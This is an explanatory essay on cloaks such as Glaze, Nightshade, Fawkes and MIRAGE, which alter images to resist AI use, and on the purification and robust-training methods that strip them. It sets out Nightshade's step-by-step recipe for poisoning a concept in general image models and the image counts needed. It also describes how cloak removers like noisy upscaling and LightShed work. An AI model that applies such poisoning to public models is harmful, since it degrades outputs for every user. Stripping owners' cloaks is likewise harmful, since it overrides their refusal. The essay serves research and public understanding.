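# Should AI Systems Be Robust to Inputs That People Alter to Refuse AI Use?

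## Cloaked images and text, and the question they raise

A cloak is a change to an image, text or recording that is meant to stop or spoil its use by AI models but leave it usable by people. The best-known cloaks come from Glaze and Nightshade, two free programs for artists that a computer science laboratory at the University of Chicago released in March 2023 and early 2024. Both slightly alter a picture's pixels so that it looks much the same to a person, but a model that trains on it learns the wrong style or the wrong object. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025) traces the two programs to a 2022 email in which the Belgian illustrator Kim Van Deun asked the laboratory whether Fawkes, its earlier cloak for photographs of faces, would also protect her art. It would not, and Ben Zhao, who leads the laboratory with Heather Zheng, set out to build something that would.

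AI developers have long wanted their models to keep working when somebody tampers with the inputs. But the methods that protect a model from vandals and fraudsters also defeat cloaks, and removing a cloak may remove the only sign in the file that its owner did not agree to AI use.

### One painting's route into a model

Suppose a painter runs a new work through Nightshade and then Glaze before posting it online. The illustrator Mignon Zakuga does this with every piece, according to Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI 'Poison' into Their Art*, although a single image can take hours. A crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, archives the painter's page. Someone building a training set then searches the archive for image links with captions, downloads the images and filters them. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes these steps for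 CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs. Finally, a cleaning program detects and removes the cloak, and the model learns from the painting as if the painter had never altered it.

Cleaning is the only part of this that isn't routine. Researchers have shown that it can work. LightShed, which the University of Cambridge announced in June 2025 with partners in Darmstadt and San Antonio, detects known types of cloak and removes them, making the images usable for training again. Its makers published it as a warning to artists. Large developers say little about whether they remove cloaks, but smaller-scale attempts are on record. Slides by Shan (2023), the doctoral student who coded Glaze's algorithm, show someone's attempt to get around the cloak on Karla Ortiz's *Musa Victoriosa*, the first painting ever Glazed.

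### Terms

Engineers call the set of small changes in a cloaked picture a perturbation and write it δ. If x is the original picture, treated as a list of pixel values, the painter publishes x + δ. The cloaking program keeps δ small enough that people notice little, but the Glaze Project, as the Chicago team calls itself, concedes that the changes show more on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. Text has no pixels, so a cloak on text may consist of invisible characters, letters that look like the usual ones, or hidden wording that a reader never sees but a model processes along with the rest.

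Poisoning means altering training data so that a model trained on it learns something wrong. Nightshade is designed to do this. If the training data includes enough treated pictures of cars, a model asked for a car starts to produce something like a cow. Glaze targets style mimicry, in which somebody tunes an image model on one artist's works to produce new images in that artist's style, and it poisons only that tuned model. Other cloaks act on models that have finished training, so they don't poison anything.

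Robustness is a model's ability to behave as its developer intends when somebody has altered inputs to mislead it. Success is defined by the developer's intention, regardless of why someone altered the input. One way to achieve robustness is purification, which means processing a file to remove a perturbation before a model uses it. Removing a cloak is deliberate when a developer purifies a file because they know or suspect it is cloaked, and incidental when routine processing, such as resizing, happens to remove the cloak. The Glaze Project maintains that cropping, resizing and compression do not break Glaze.

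A model can learn from a file while the developer builds or tunes the model (training use), or process the file when somebody asks the finished model to, for instance, edit a photograph or recognise the face in it (run-time use). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) similarly sorts attacks on machine learning by life-cycle stage in its official vocabulary, as well as by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *Geometry Cloak* (2024) describes a run-time example, a cloak that disrupts models which reconstruct a three-dimensional object from a picture of it.

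The difference matters for anyone who wants to refuse AI use. Training happens before the painter knows about it and affects everything the model later produces. If a crawler has already taken the uncloaked picture, a cloak comes too late. At run time, one person makes one request about one file, and the system can still decline.

### What a developer can do with a cloaked file

A developer has four options, and each has a form in training and a form at run time.

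| Option | Training use | Run-time use |
|---|---|---|
| Use it as it is | The model learns from the file with the cloak in it | The model processes the file with the cloak in it |
| Purify it | The developer removes the cloak and trains on the result | The system removes the cloak before the model processes the file |
| Exclude it | The developer leaves the file out of the training set | The system declines to process the file |
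| Ask the owner | The developer seeks permission before training | The system or its operator seeks permission from the owner, who may not be the person who uploaded the file |

Using the file as it is requires no decision, and it happens by default when nobody checks for cloaks. The cloak may then do harm, or it may have no effect, because a developer can also train the model itself to be insensitive to small perturbations. In that case the painter is as unprotected as if her file had been purified, even though nobody has altered it.

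Training pipelines already exclude images on a huge scale for reasons of quality. The pipeline in the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) includes a texture filter that discards images with overly complex textures, which often go with noise or meaningless patterns. *Mage-Flow* (2026) describes texture and watermark filters in a pipeline that reduces about 10 billion raw image-caption pairs to about 1.3 billion. If such a filter discarded a cloaked painting, it would keep the painting out of training, as the painter wished, but without taking her wish into account. It is unclear how often these filters catch cloaks, since cloaking programs try to keep their patterns faint. Developers could also filter less. *LACON* (2026) objects that developers of the leading image models discard more than half of their raw data, and proposes keeping nearly all of it, including faulty-looking pictures, and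 giving the model quality scores as labels.

Some people who cloak their pictures want more than to have them left out of training data. The Glaze Project's *Nightshade Software User Guide* advises artists not to label treated images, because model trainers would then find them and filter them out, and the poison would not work. Dropping the file satisfies an artist who only wants her own work left alone, but not one who hopes to make unlicensed scraping expensive for everybody.

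The Chicago team would like developers to ask for permission. Zhao told Scientific American that Nightshade could in theory push companies to pay for image rights instead of spending time cleaning scraped data. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) records that OpenAI already has licensing agreements with large publishers, including Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith. Individual artists are much harder to reach. Public datasets such as CommonPool list the address of the image file and the caption, but not the page where the picture appeared. Lee and colleagues examined the 50 web domains that supply the most images in an English-language sample of CommonPool and found that about 46% of the images from those domains were hosted by content delivery networks or website hosting services. These addresses seldom show whose picture it is, so a developer who wanted to ask permission would often not know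 whom to contact.

### How many people cloak their work

Nightshade passed 250,000 downloads within five days of its launch in January 2024, according to The Week's *Nightshade*. In March 2025, Chicago magazine reported more than 5 million downloads for Glaze and more than 2 million for Nightshade. By June, the two tools together had more than 8.8 million, according to *Light in the darkness* (Paradowski, 2025), a press release from the Technical University of Darmstadt. The University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025) rounds that total to almost nine million.

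Downloads do not show how many works online are cloaked. An artist may download every new version, or try the program once and give up, and artists who use WebGlaze, the team's browser service, download nothing. The cloaked pictures are also hard to count because, as *GLEAN* (2024) notes, Glazed images online are not labeled. When Lee and colleagues searched CommonPool for signs of refusal, they checked copyright notices, watermarks, metadata, terms of service and robots.txt files, which list what crawlers should leave alone on a website, but they did not look for cloaks.

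*Somesite I Used To Crawl* gives some idea of how artists who worry about AI protect their work. Of the 203 artists it surveyed, 169 had done something to protect their work, and 71% of those 169 used Glaze. That is roughly 120 people, or six in ten of the whole sample. The share among artists in general is probably lower, because the researchers recruited through artists' professional networks and asked participants to pass the survey on. The figures are good evidence that cloaking is an ordinary practice in some professional circles, but they don't measure what fraction of a training set is cloaked.

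### Protection and abuse

The Glaze Project describes Glaze as "a system designed to protect human artists by disrupting style mimicry". It treats the people who strip cloaks as the attackers. Its website lists two "known attacks against Glaze", both methods that researchers published for getting around the cloak. The team describes Nightshade less consistently. At the start of the user guide, it promises to help artists protect their artwork, but further down it calls the program "a poison attack".

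OpenAI has used the opposite vocabulary at least once, when a spokesperson said the company wanted systems "more robust against this type of abuse". The remark appeared in Melissa Heikkilä's article *The AI lab waging a guerrilla war over exploitative AI*, published by MIT Technology Review in November 2024, and became better known through *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as "Abuse"* on 80 Level, a website for digital artists. According to 80 Level, Heikkilä had asked the makers of DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion for their side of the story, and only OpenAI, which makes DALL-E, replied. The spokesperson also mentioned continuing work on safety measures, but did not directly address data poisoning. A year earlier, MIT Technology Review had asked Meta, Google, Stability AI and OpenAI how they might respond to Nightshade, and none replied, according to a passage reproduced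 in *New data poisoning tool lets artists fight back*.

80 Level concluded that OpenAI regards artists' use of both tools as abuse, and that the tools therefore work. The first conclusion is plausible given the article's subject, but the spokesperson named neither tool in the words 80 Level quotes. The phrase fits Nightshade better than Glaze, since Nightshade targets models that companies train on scraped pictures, while Glaze mainly targets individuals who tune a model on one artist's work. The second conclusion does not follow, because a company can prepare for a threat that has never harmed it.

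Each side uses the word "robust" to describe something different. The Glaze Project says it designed Glaze "to be as robust as possible", meaning the cloak should survive attempts to remove it. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), "robust mimicry" is copying that succeeds despite the cloak. OpenAI's spokesperson used the word to describe the company's systems. Because a more robust cloak makes mimicry less robust, praise for robustness tells readers little unless they know what is being called robust.

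### The question

Should AI systems be robust to inputs that people alter to refuse AI use? A single yes or no would have to cover cases that have little in common.

Covering up a stop sign may cause a self-driving car to miss it, so every passenger has reason to want a car that still recognizes it. Someone who cloaks a portrait before posting it also interferes with a machine's input, but the picture is her own, and nobody's safety depends on a model learning from it. The two alterations can rest on the same mathematics, and then a developer can't tell from the perturbation δ alone which one the system has received.

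The same cloaked file may also end up in different systems, such as a company's general image model, a model that a hobbyist tunes on a single artist, or an app that describes photographs to a blind user. Making one of these systems robust to cloaking does not commit anyone to making the others robust. A developer could, for example, build the app to describe cloaked photographs correctly and still keep those photographs out of every training set.

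Who benefits from robustness also varies. Purifying the painter's file benefits the developer and its customers but harms the painter. If a developer instead blocks a poison that would have made the model draw cows when asked for cars, everyone who asks for a car benefits, including people who never copied an artist. Both steps make a system more robust. Anyone asking whether AI systems should be robust therefore has to specify which alteration, which system, and whose benefit they mean.

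## How a cloak is made

Most programs that cloak images look for a perturbation δ that changes the image a great deal for a model but very little for a person. To find it, the program needs a feature extractor, the part of a model that turns an image into the list of numbers, called features, that the model works with. Images that a model treats as alike have features that lie close together, so a cloak that moves an image's features far enough makes the model treat it as a different image.

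Let F be the feature extractor, x the original picture, and t a target picture that x should come to resemble in its features. The program then solves this problem:

minimise D(F(x + δ), F(t)), subject to size(δ) ≤ p

D is the distance between two lists of features, and p is the budget, the largest visible change the cloak's maker will accept. Some cloaks have no target and push the features of x + δ as far as possible from those of x.

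Makers of cloaks measure the size of their changes in different ways. The simplest budget caps the change to each pixel. Fawkes uses DSSIM, a formula that compares the structure of two pictures patch by patch, while Glaze and Nightshade use LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to people. The scales are unrelated, so a budget of 0.007 on one isn't necessarily stricter than 0.05 on another.

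At each step of the search, the computer works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would bring the features closer to the target. It changes every pixel slightly in the direction that helps, then corrects or penalises any change over budget. Glaze runs 500 of these steps for each picture and Fawkes runs 1,000.

### Why small changes add up

Suppose a model has only one feature, which it computes by multiplying each pixel's value by a weight and adding the results. The picture has 10,000 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The budget allows each pixel to change by at most 0.03, which is about eight of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

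A program with access to the weights brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.03 and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change raises the feature by 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, so all 10,000 changes raise it by 3. If the program still changes every pixel by 0.03 but chooses at random whether to brighten or darken it, about half the changes raise the feature and half lower it. The average shift is then zero, and its typical size is √10,000 × 0.0003 = 0.03, a hundred times smaller than before.

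The gap between aligned and random changes widens as pictures get bigger. With 40,000 pixels, aligned changes shift the feature by 12, but random ones shift it by only about 0.06. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule that if a picture has n pixels, the weights have average size m and each pixel may change by ε, the feature can grow by εmn. Real networks are not simple sums, but the paper argues that they behave enough like sums for the same trick to work.

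Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) tested this on an image editor in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*. Their computed perturbations spoiled the editor's results, but random noise of the same strength left them almost the same as for untouched pictures.

### Fawkes: hiding a face

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) designed Fawkes to stop companies and governments from using people's posted photographs to train models that recognise them. They had in mind firms like Clearview.ai, which had collected more than 3 billion photos from the web. The user cloaks her photos before posting them. A model trained on the cloaked photos learns the wrong face for her and fails to recognise her in later, uncloaked pictures, such as those from a street camera.

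The program first picks another person as the target. It draws candidates at random from a public photo collection, averages the features of each candidate's pictures, and chooses the candidate whose average is furthest from the features of the user's own photos. It then pairs each of the user's photos with a photo of the target and searches for a perturbation that brings their features closer together while keeping the visible change small (DSSIM below 0.007). Using a target makes the search faster than simply maximising the distance from the user's real face, and it avoids extreme feature values that a tracker could spot. The user then has to keep uncloaked photos offline, for example by removing her name from pictures that friends have posted.

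The target person doesn't have to be in the tracker's database. The model has learned to associate the user's name with features near the target's, so when it processes the user's real face, it returns the name of whoever in the database has the closest features. This only works if the database includes other people. Protection, the share of uncloaked photos of the user that the model misidentified, was 68% when the database held two people and above 99% when it held more than six.

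When Fawkes and the tracker used the same feature extractor, protection reached 100% at budgets above 0.005. It stayed above 80% when half of the training photos were uncloaked, as long as the user also set up a decoy identity.

### Glaze: shifting a style

Fawkes could not protect Van Deun's paintings because image generators need different features from face recognisers. A face recogniser's features mostly record what distinguishes one person from another. A generator must be able to rebuild the picture, so its features also record objects, positions and colours. A cloak that shifts all of these at once uses most of its distortion budget on features unrelated to the artist's style.

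Nobody has a formula for style, so *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) uses an image model to isolate it. Glaze first takes a large set of candidate styles, such as Van Gogh's, and measures how far each is from the artist's own. It picks a target at random between the 50th and 75th percentile of distance, so that the two styles are clearly different. An existing image model then repaints the artist's picture in the target style, keeping the subject and composition. Finally, Glaze searches for a perturbation that gives the original picture the features of the repainted one, while limiting the visible change to an LPIPS of 0.05. Because the two pictures differ mainly in style, the perturbation mainly alters the features that represent style. In 2023 this took about 1.2 minutes per picture on a graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor.

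To test Glaze, the researchers tried to imitate artists' styles themselves. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, then the newest version of a popular open image generator, on works by four living artists and 195 historical ones, and used it to generate new pictures in each style. Artists then compared originals and imitations for 13 of these painters and rated how well the protection had worked. They rated it successful 4.6% of the time when the works were not cloaked, 93.3% when they were cloaked with Glaze, and 87.2% when only a quarter of the works used for fine-tuning were cloaked.

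These ratings measure whether artists would be satisfied, which is a sensible test for a tool made for artists but slightly different from whether a style had been copied. An imitation that was simply ugly counted as a success for Glaze. The 1,156 participants in the main survey had also heard of the survey through artists' professional networks, and 97% of respondents expected AI mimicry to reduce some artists' job security, so they were hardly neutral. But they also had to accept the visible changes that cloaking makes, and over 92% said they would post a picture cloaked at this budget in place of the original.

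### Nightshade: corrupting a concept

A mimic may need only 20 or 30 pictures, while a general image model trains on hundreds of millions. But Shan, Ding and colleagues, who introduced Nightshade, noticed that only a small share of those images relate to any one concept. In LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of the nouns they checked each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of the captions. Someone using cloaked pictures to corrupt what a model learns about dragons therefore only has to outweigh the pictures of dragons and closely related things.

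The crude way to do this is to post pictures of cats with captions about dogs. It took the researchers 500 to 1,000 such pictures to corrupt one concept, and a developer can easily filter them out because caption and picture don't match. Nightshade avoids the mismatch. To turn dogs into cats, it proceeds as follows:

1. It collects captioned photographs of dogs and keeps those whose captions are most clearly about dogs.
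2. It asks an image generator for "a photo of a cat" many times over, which produces very typical cats.
3. It pairs each dog photograph with one of these cats and searches for a perturbation that gives the dog the cat's features, with LPIPS held to 0.07.

The result still looks like a dog to a person and has a truthful caption, but a model that trains on it learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of a cat. The poison is stronger when those features come from typical images of cats, because Nightshade's pictures then all push the model in the same direction. Ordinary photographs of dogs vary so much that their effects on the model partly cancel out, like the random changes in the toy example.

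The team tested Nightshade on four image models. Fifty poisoned images made the models fail on the chosen concept 70 to 80% of the time, and 200 raised this to over 84%. The damage spread to related terms. Poisoning "dog" in Stable Diffusion XL, a leading open model at the time, also made it fail on "puppy" and "husky". Poisoning "fantasy art" changed what it drew when asked for a painting by the fantasy artist Michael Whelan. Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 images each made even the model's pictures of untargeted concepts much worse. By two standard scores, it did worse than an image generator from 2017.

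Three of the four models had finished their main training, and the researchers added the poison to an update of only 100,000 new images. They trained the fourth from scratch on 1 million. The results therefore don't show that 50 pictures can spoil a model trained on the whole web. For the fourth model, the number of poisoned pictures needed was about 2% of the number of clean pictures related to the concept, so a concept with 100,000 clean pictures needed about 2,000 poisoned ones. The test with 250 concepts used 25,000 poisoned images, which would be a fifth of all the images in an update with 100,000 clean ones. The results do show that poisoning one concept takes far fewer pictures than people had assumed, since they thought it required poisoning a fixed share of the entire dataset.

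The figures for Fawkes, Glaze and Nightshade come from the tools' own developers and apply to models from 2020 to 2024. Other researchers have since found ways around these cloaks.

### Three variants

*Anti-DreamBooth* (Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) protects people from fake pictures of themselves. DreamBooth is a method for tuning an image generator on a few photographs of one person so that it can show that person in any scene. Such generators are diffusion models, which are trained by adding random noise to a picture and having the network learn to predict the noise so that it can be removed. The training loss measures how far off the prediction is. Anti-DreamBooth searches for a cloak that makes this loss as large as possible while changing no pixel by more than 0.05. Because the tuned model will itself have learned from the cloaked photos, the program alternates between training a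 stand-in model on the photos and adjusting the cloak to increase that model's loss.

In one set of tests, DreamBooth learned each person's face from four photographs. Cloaking the photographs raised the share of its pictures with no detectable face from 7% to 63%. On a second collection of faces, the share rose less, from 10% to 31%. Versions of the cloak that aimed at a target picture, as Fawkes and Glaze do, hardly worked. The cloak also protected less when some of the photographs were clean. In the first set, the share of pictures with no detectable face fell to 29% with two clean photographs out of four, and to 8% with three.

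Mist, a cloak for artists, likewise interferes with how a diffusion model removes noise. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), this makes Mist harder to remove than Glaze with some kinds of processing, but leaves more visible traces on the picture.

PhotoGuard, Salman and colleagues' cloak, acts at run time. It is for someone who fears that a stranger will download a photo and edit it with an AI model. The simpler version targets the encoder, the feature extractor that many diffusion models use to compress a picture before working on it. It changes each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, which gives the photo roughly the features of a plain grey image. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion to put two men from a cloaked photo into a wedding scene, it still drew men in wedding suits, but the picture was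 visibly wrong. A stronger version targets the whole editing process, so that the final output is close to grey and even the suits disappear. It needs so much memory that the researchers could run it on only a few steps of the process at a time.

The encoder seems to be the weak point of these models. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that bypassing the encoder and trying to disturb the noise-predicting network directly barely changed the tuned model's pictures.

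In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) took the opposite approach to Anti-DreamBooth and searched for perturbations that make the training loss as small as possible. A model learns by correcting its errors, so it learns almost nothing from a picture that produces almost no error. It learns only to link the perturbation with the label, which is useless for clean pictures. When they cloaked every training image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, the accuracy of a model trained on them fell from about 95% to 20%, where guessing would give 10%.

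### What each cloak prevents and what it damages

| Cloak | What it tries to prevent | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fawkes | Recognition of one person | It learns a wrong face for that person |
| Glaze | Mimicry of one artist | A copy tuned on the artist's work paints in a different style |
| Anti-DreamBooth | Fake pictures of one person | A copy tuned on the person's photos produces distorted images |
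| PhotoGuard | Editing of one picture | Nothing; the edit of that picture fails |
| Unlearnable examples | All useful learning from the cloaked data | It gains little from that data |
| Nightshade | Unlicensed training in general | It draws the wrong thing for every user who asks for the poisoned concept |

PhotoGuard and unlearnable examples only withhold a benefit. A model that fails to edit a cloaked photo still works normally on an uncloaked one. Unlearnable examples cut accuracy from 95% to 20% because the model had nothing else to learn from. When Huang and colleagues cloaked only 80% of the images, accuracy was about 87%, compared with 84% for a model trained on the clean 20% alone. The cloaked images therefore did no harm and even helped a little. For the developer, the result is close to that of excluding them.

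Glaze and Anti-DreamBooth do damage a model, but only a copy that someone has tuned on one person's work or face. Most raters thought that attempts to mimic an artist failed even when three quarters of the artist's works were uncloaked, which suggests that Glaze does more than withhold the cloaked pictures.

Fawkes is harder to classify because a tracker's model can still recognise everybody else, but may misidentify the user as another person when they walk past a camera. In a shop, this would make an advertising profile inaccurate, but if the police are using the system, the mistake could affect a person who never cloaked anything.

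Only Nightshade is designed to damage a model that the general public uses. Its makers present this as a deterrent to developers who ignore opt-outs.

### Working on models the maker has never seen

A painter who posts a cloaked picture doesn't know which models will process it, and some of those models may not exist yet. The cloaking program has to compute δ on a stand-in, usually an open model. It could in theory tailor the cloak to a company's private model by sending it thousands of trial pictures. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of doing so at more than 50 dollars per image. Cloaks therefore depend on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation computed on one model to work on another.

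Cloaks transfer between models because models that learn the same task from similar data end up with similar weights. Even slight similarity is enough. In the toy example, suppose a second model's weights have the same size as the first's, but the same sign for only 60% of the pixels. The changes at those 6,000 pixels raise the second model's feature by 1.8 and the changes at the other 4,000 lower it by 1.2, so the net shift is 0.6. That is a fifth of the effect on the first model, but 20 times the effect of random changes. If the signs agree for only half of the pixels, the cloak does no better than chance. Goodfellow and colleagues made the general point that a perturbation only has to go in roughly the right direction.

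Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, found that whether an attack built on a stand-in model also works on the target depends mainly on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the stand-in is. This holds for poisoned training data as well as for inputs to a finished model. The Fawkes team drew on a related finding by Demontis and colleagues, that perturbations transfer better if the stand-in is itself hard to fool. The team trained its feature extractors further on perturbed faces, so that only more universal changes would move the features, and used these extractors to compute new cloaks.

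The researchers tried both kinds of cloak on three commercial face recognition services, using 50 photos of one researcher for training and 32 uncloaked photos of the same person for testing. The table shows how often each service failed to recognise that person.

| Service | No cloak | Ordinary cloak | Cloak from a hardened extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 0% | 100% | 100% |
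| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

One person's face is a small sample, but the difference is large. An ordinary cloak that worked perfectly against one service was useless against another, and the user would have had no way of knowing. Developers train models to resist perturbations so that cloaks and attacks fail, but here that training produced better cloaks.

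The later tools transferred well between the models of their day. Artists rated Glaze successful more than 90% of the time when the mimic's feature extractor differed from the one used for cloaking. With 200 poisoned images, Nightshade succeeded between 72% and 90% of the time when the poisoner and the developer used different models. It did best when the poisoner had the most capable model. Le and colleagues computed cloaks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 that worked about as well against version 2.1 as cloaks made for that version. But these models were fairly closely related.

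Cloaks made on one model have had mixed results against others in recent tests. *BlurGuard* (2025) describes a cloak computed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 that protects pictures better than PhotoGuard against two much newer open models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. *VOID* (2026) reports a cloak made on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that reduces older models' output to noise and distorts colours and content in the output of newer FLUX models. Cloaks have mostly failed against the big commercial editors. Nasery and colleagues tested earlier editing cloaks on OpenAI's GPT-Image, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and found that none of them was effective.

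Their own cloak, MIRAGE, avoids the problem by targeting the content filter instead of the image generator. Commercial editors check each uploaded picture for banned content, such as gore or sexual images, before they edit it. MIRAGE gives an innocent photo features similar to those of banned pictures, using several open models as stand-ins for the private filter. All three systems refused the altered photos more than 88% of the time, whatever the user asked for. The owner gets the refusal she wanted, but only because the system misclassifies her photo as obscene or violent.

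A cloak isn't guaranteed to work on future models, and a photo's owner can't update the cloak on copies that others have already downloaded. Salman and colleagues acknowledged this and proposed that developers offer a service for cloaking photos against their models, then train each new model so that the old perturbations still work on it. Cloaks would then depend on a weakness that developers had deliberately kept rather than one they had failed to fix.

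## How purification and robust training remove a cloak

A developer can address that weakness by purifying cloaked files or by using robust training, which makes the model less sensitive to perturbations. Researchers developed both methods to protect classifiers, models that sort pictures into categories, from people trying to cause errors.

### Drowning a cloak in noise

Diffusion purification uses a diffusion model, the kind of model that Mist and Anti-DreamBooth try to disrupt. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds random noise to a suspect picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. The noise covers the perturbation along with some of the picture's detail. Because the diffusion model learned from ordinary pictures, it replaces what was covered with what an ordinary picture would probably contain.

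The noising step turns the cloaked picture x + δ into

√α (x + δ) + √(1 − α) ε

where ε is random noise with a variance of 1 at each pixel and α is the share of the signal that the step keeps. At α = 1 the picture is unchanged, and at α = 0 only noise remains. The uncloaked picture x goes through the same step without δ, so the two noised versions differ only in their averages, which lie √α δ apart. *CLIPure* (2025) gives the general formula for the divergence between two such distributions, a measure of how easily someone could tell them apart. For the cloaked and uncloaked pictures, the divergence is

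α‖δ‖² / (2(1 − α))

where ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. In the toy example of the previous section, the cloak changed each of 10,000 pixels by 0.03, so ‖δ‖² = 10,000 × 0.0009 = 9. The last column of the table shows how often someone who had both versions could, at best, say which one a noised picture came from. Pure guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Signal kept (α) | Divergence | Best possible rate of correct guesses |
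|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40.5 | over 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 69% |

At α = 0.9, the noise on a typical pixel is about ten times as large as the cloak's change to it. The cloaked and uncloaked versions are still easy to tell apart because the evidence adds up over 10,000 pixels, just as the cloak's effect on the model does. Once the noise has hidden the difference, denoising cannot restore it, since the diffusion model has only the noised picture.

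Noise hides the rest of the picture along with the cloak. *LoRID* (2024) gives the ratio of signal to noise as α/(1 − α), which falls from 9 at α = 0.9 to 1 at 0.5 and about 0.11 at 0.1. Broad shapes and colours survive longest because they extend over many pixels. Fine brushwork disappears much sooner, and the diffusion model replaces it with its own texture. Nie and colleagues prove that the divergence between the cloaked and uncloaked versions keeps shrinking as noise increases, but they also show that more noise lets the purified picture drift further from the original, so they recommend a fairly small amount. Purification only has to make the perturbation too weak to mislead the model, not make the two versions indistinguishable.

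Later purifiers try to lose less detail. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe one called GrIDPure in *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization*. It splits a picture into overlapping tiles, cleans each with only a little noise and averages the overlaps. Another, IMPRESS, targets cloaks that work by disturbing an image model's encoder. Because of the same disturbance, when the model compresses a cloaked picture and rebuilds it, the result doesn't match the picture that went in, so IMPRESS adjusts the picture until the two match. Xu and colleagues built their own method around this mismatch and report that it outperforms DiffPure, GrIDPure and IMPRESS.

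### Training a model to withstand cloaks

Robust training leaves the file as it is. In the usual form, adversarial training, developers generate perturbed examples throughout training and teach the model to give the right answers for them. Nie and colleagues note that this mostly protects against the kind of attack used in training, and that it takes more computation than ordinary training. The first drawback matters less with cloaks, because anyone can run the cloaking programs to produce examples. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) cloaked public photos of celebrities with Fawkes and LowKey, a similar tool for photos of faces. They then tuned a feature extractor to produce similar features for each person's cloaked and uncloaked photos. The resulting system recognised users of both tools with high accuracy and was no worse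 at recognising people who hadn't cloaked their photos.

Image generators need a different approach, because tuning one on a person's photos teaches it a new word for that person. In *Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a cloak makes the generator attach this word to the perturbation instead of the face. They purify the photos, then tune the generator with a separate word for the remaining noise, so that the person's word attaches to the face. They tested this against seven cloaks and report better results than with purification alone.

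### How much protection survives

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, by Robert Hönig, Javier Rando, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, tests how well cloaks protect artists when a mimic tries to remove them. The researchers used three tools, Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, and four removal methods:

- adding a little random noise
- DiffPure
- "noisy upscaling", which adds noise and then runs a program that enlarges and sharpens pictures
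- an extended version of IMPRESS

They also tried mimicry with no attempt at removal.

They chose ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, and cloaked 18 works by each. For every combination of tool and method, they tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on an artist's works and had it generate pictures for ten prompts. Paid online raters, five per pair, then compared each picture with one from a model tuned on the same artist's uncloaked works. Separate surveys asked which picture looked better and which was closer to the artist's style. If raters prefer the picture made from cloaked works 50% of the time, the cloak no longer offers any protection, while a figure near 0% means it works very well.

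For Glaze, the figure was 30% before anyone tried to remove the cloak, while the Glaze team's own evaluation implied at most 10%. Hönig and his co-authors attribute the gap to small differences in how the two groups tuned the model. Hönig's group used a popular public script, the Glaze team wrote its own, and an artist can't control which script a mimic uses.

Noisy upscaling was the most effective removal method, with a median above 40% across the ten artists for each of the three tools. The more elaborate version of IMPRESS had no significant advantage over the simpler methods. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) had defended Glaze in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* by arguing that the original IMPRESS did little to work by artists who were not well represented in the model's training data. Noisy upscaling weakens that defence because its success didn't depend on an artist's fame.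 It scored 42.2% for the historical artists and 43.5% for the contemporary ones.

When the researchers took the best of the four methods for each picture, mimicry from cloaked works did better than mimicry from uncloaked ones. That comparison favors mimicry from cloaked works, which got four attempts per picture instead of one. The raters were also not artists. The team wanted to recruit artists, but most of those it approached were reluctant to join a study that would show the tools' weaknesses. Artists might notice failures of style that other people miss, although the researchers argue that people without training are also the ones who buy art.

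Cloaks also protected some artists much better than others, which the averages don't show. They worked best for artists whom the model imitated badly even from uncloaked works, so some of the apparent protection came from the model's limits. An artist can't easily check whether she is among the better protected.

### Learned removal and general-purpose editors

Unlike noise-based purifiers, LightShed needs information about the cloak. According to its website, the program detects a cloaked picture, reverse-engineers the perturbation using publicly available cloaked examples, and removes it. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) found in *LightShed* that the program detected 99.98% of pictures treated with Nightshade and flagged no clean pictures. They report that it also removed the Nightshade cloaks effectively, and that a single trained model can recognise several types of cloak. Because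 LightShed estimates the perturbation and subtracts it, it should in principle replace less of the picture with generated detail than a diffusion purifier does.

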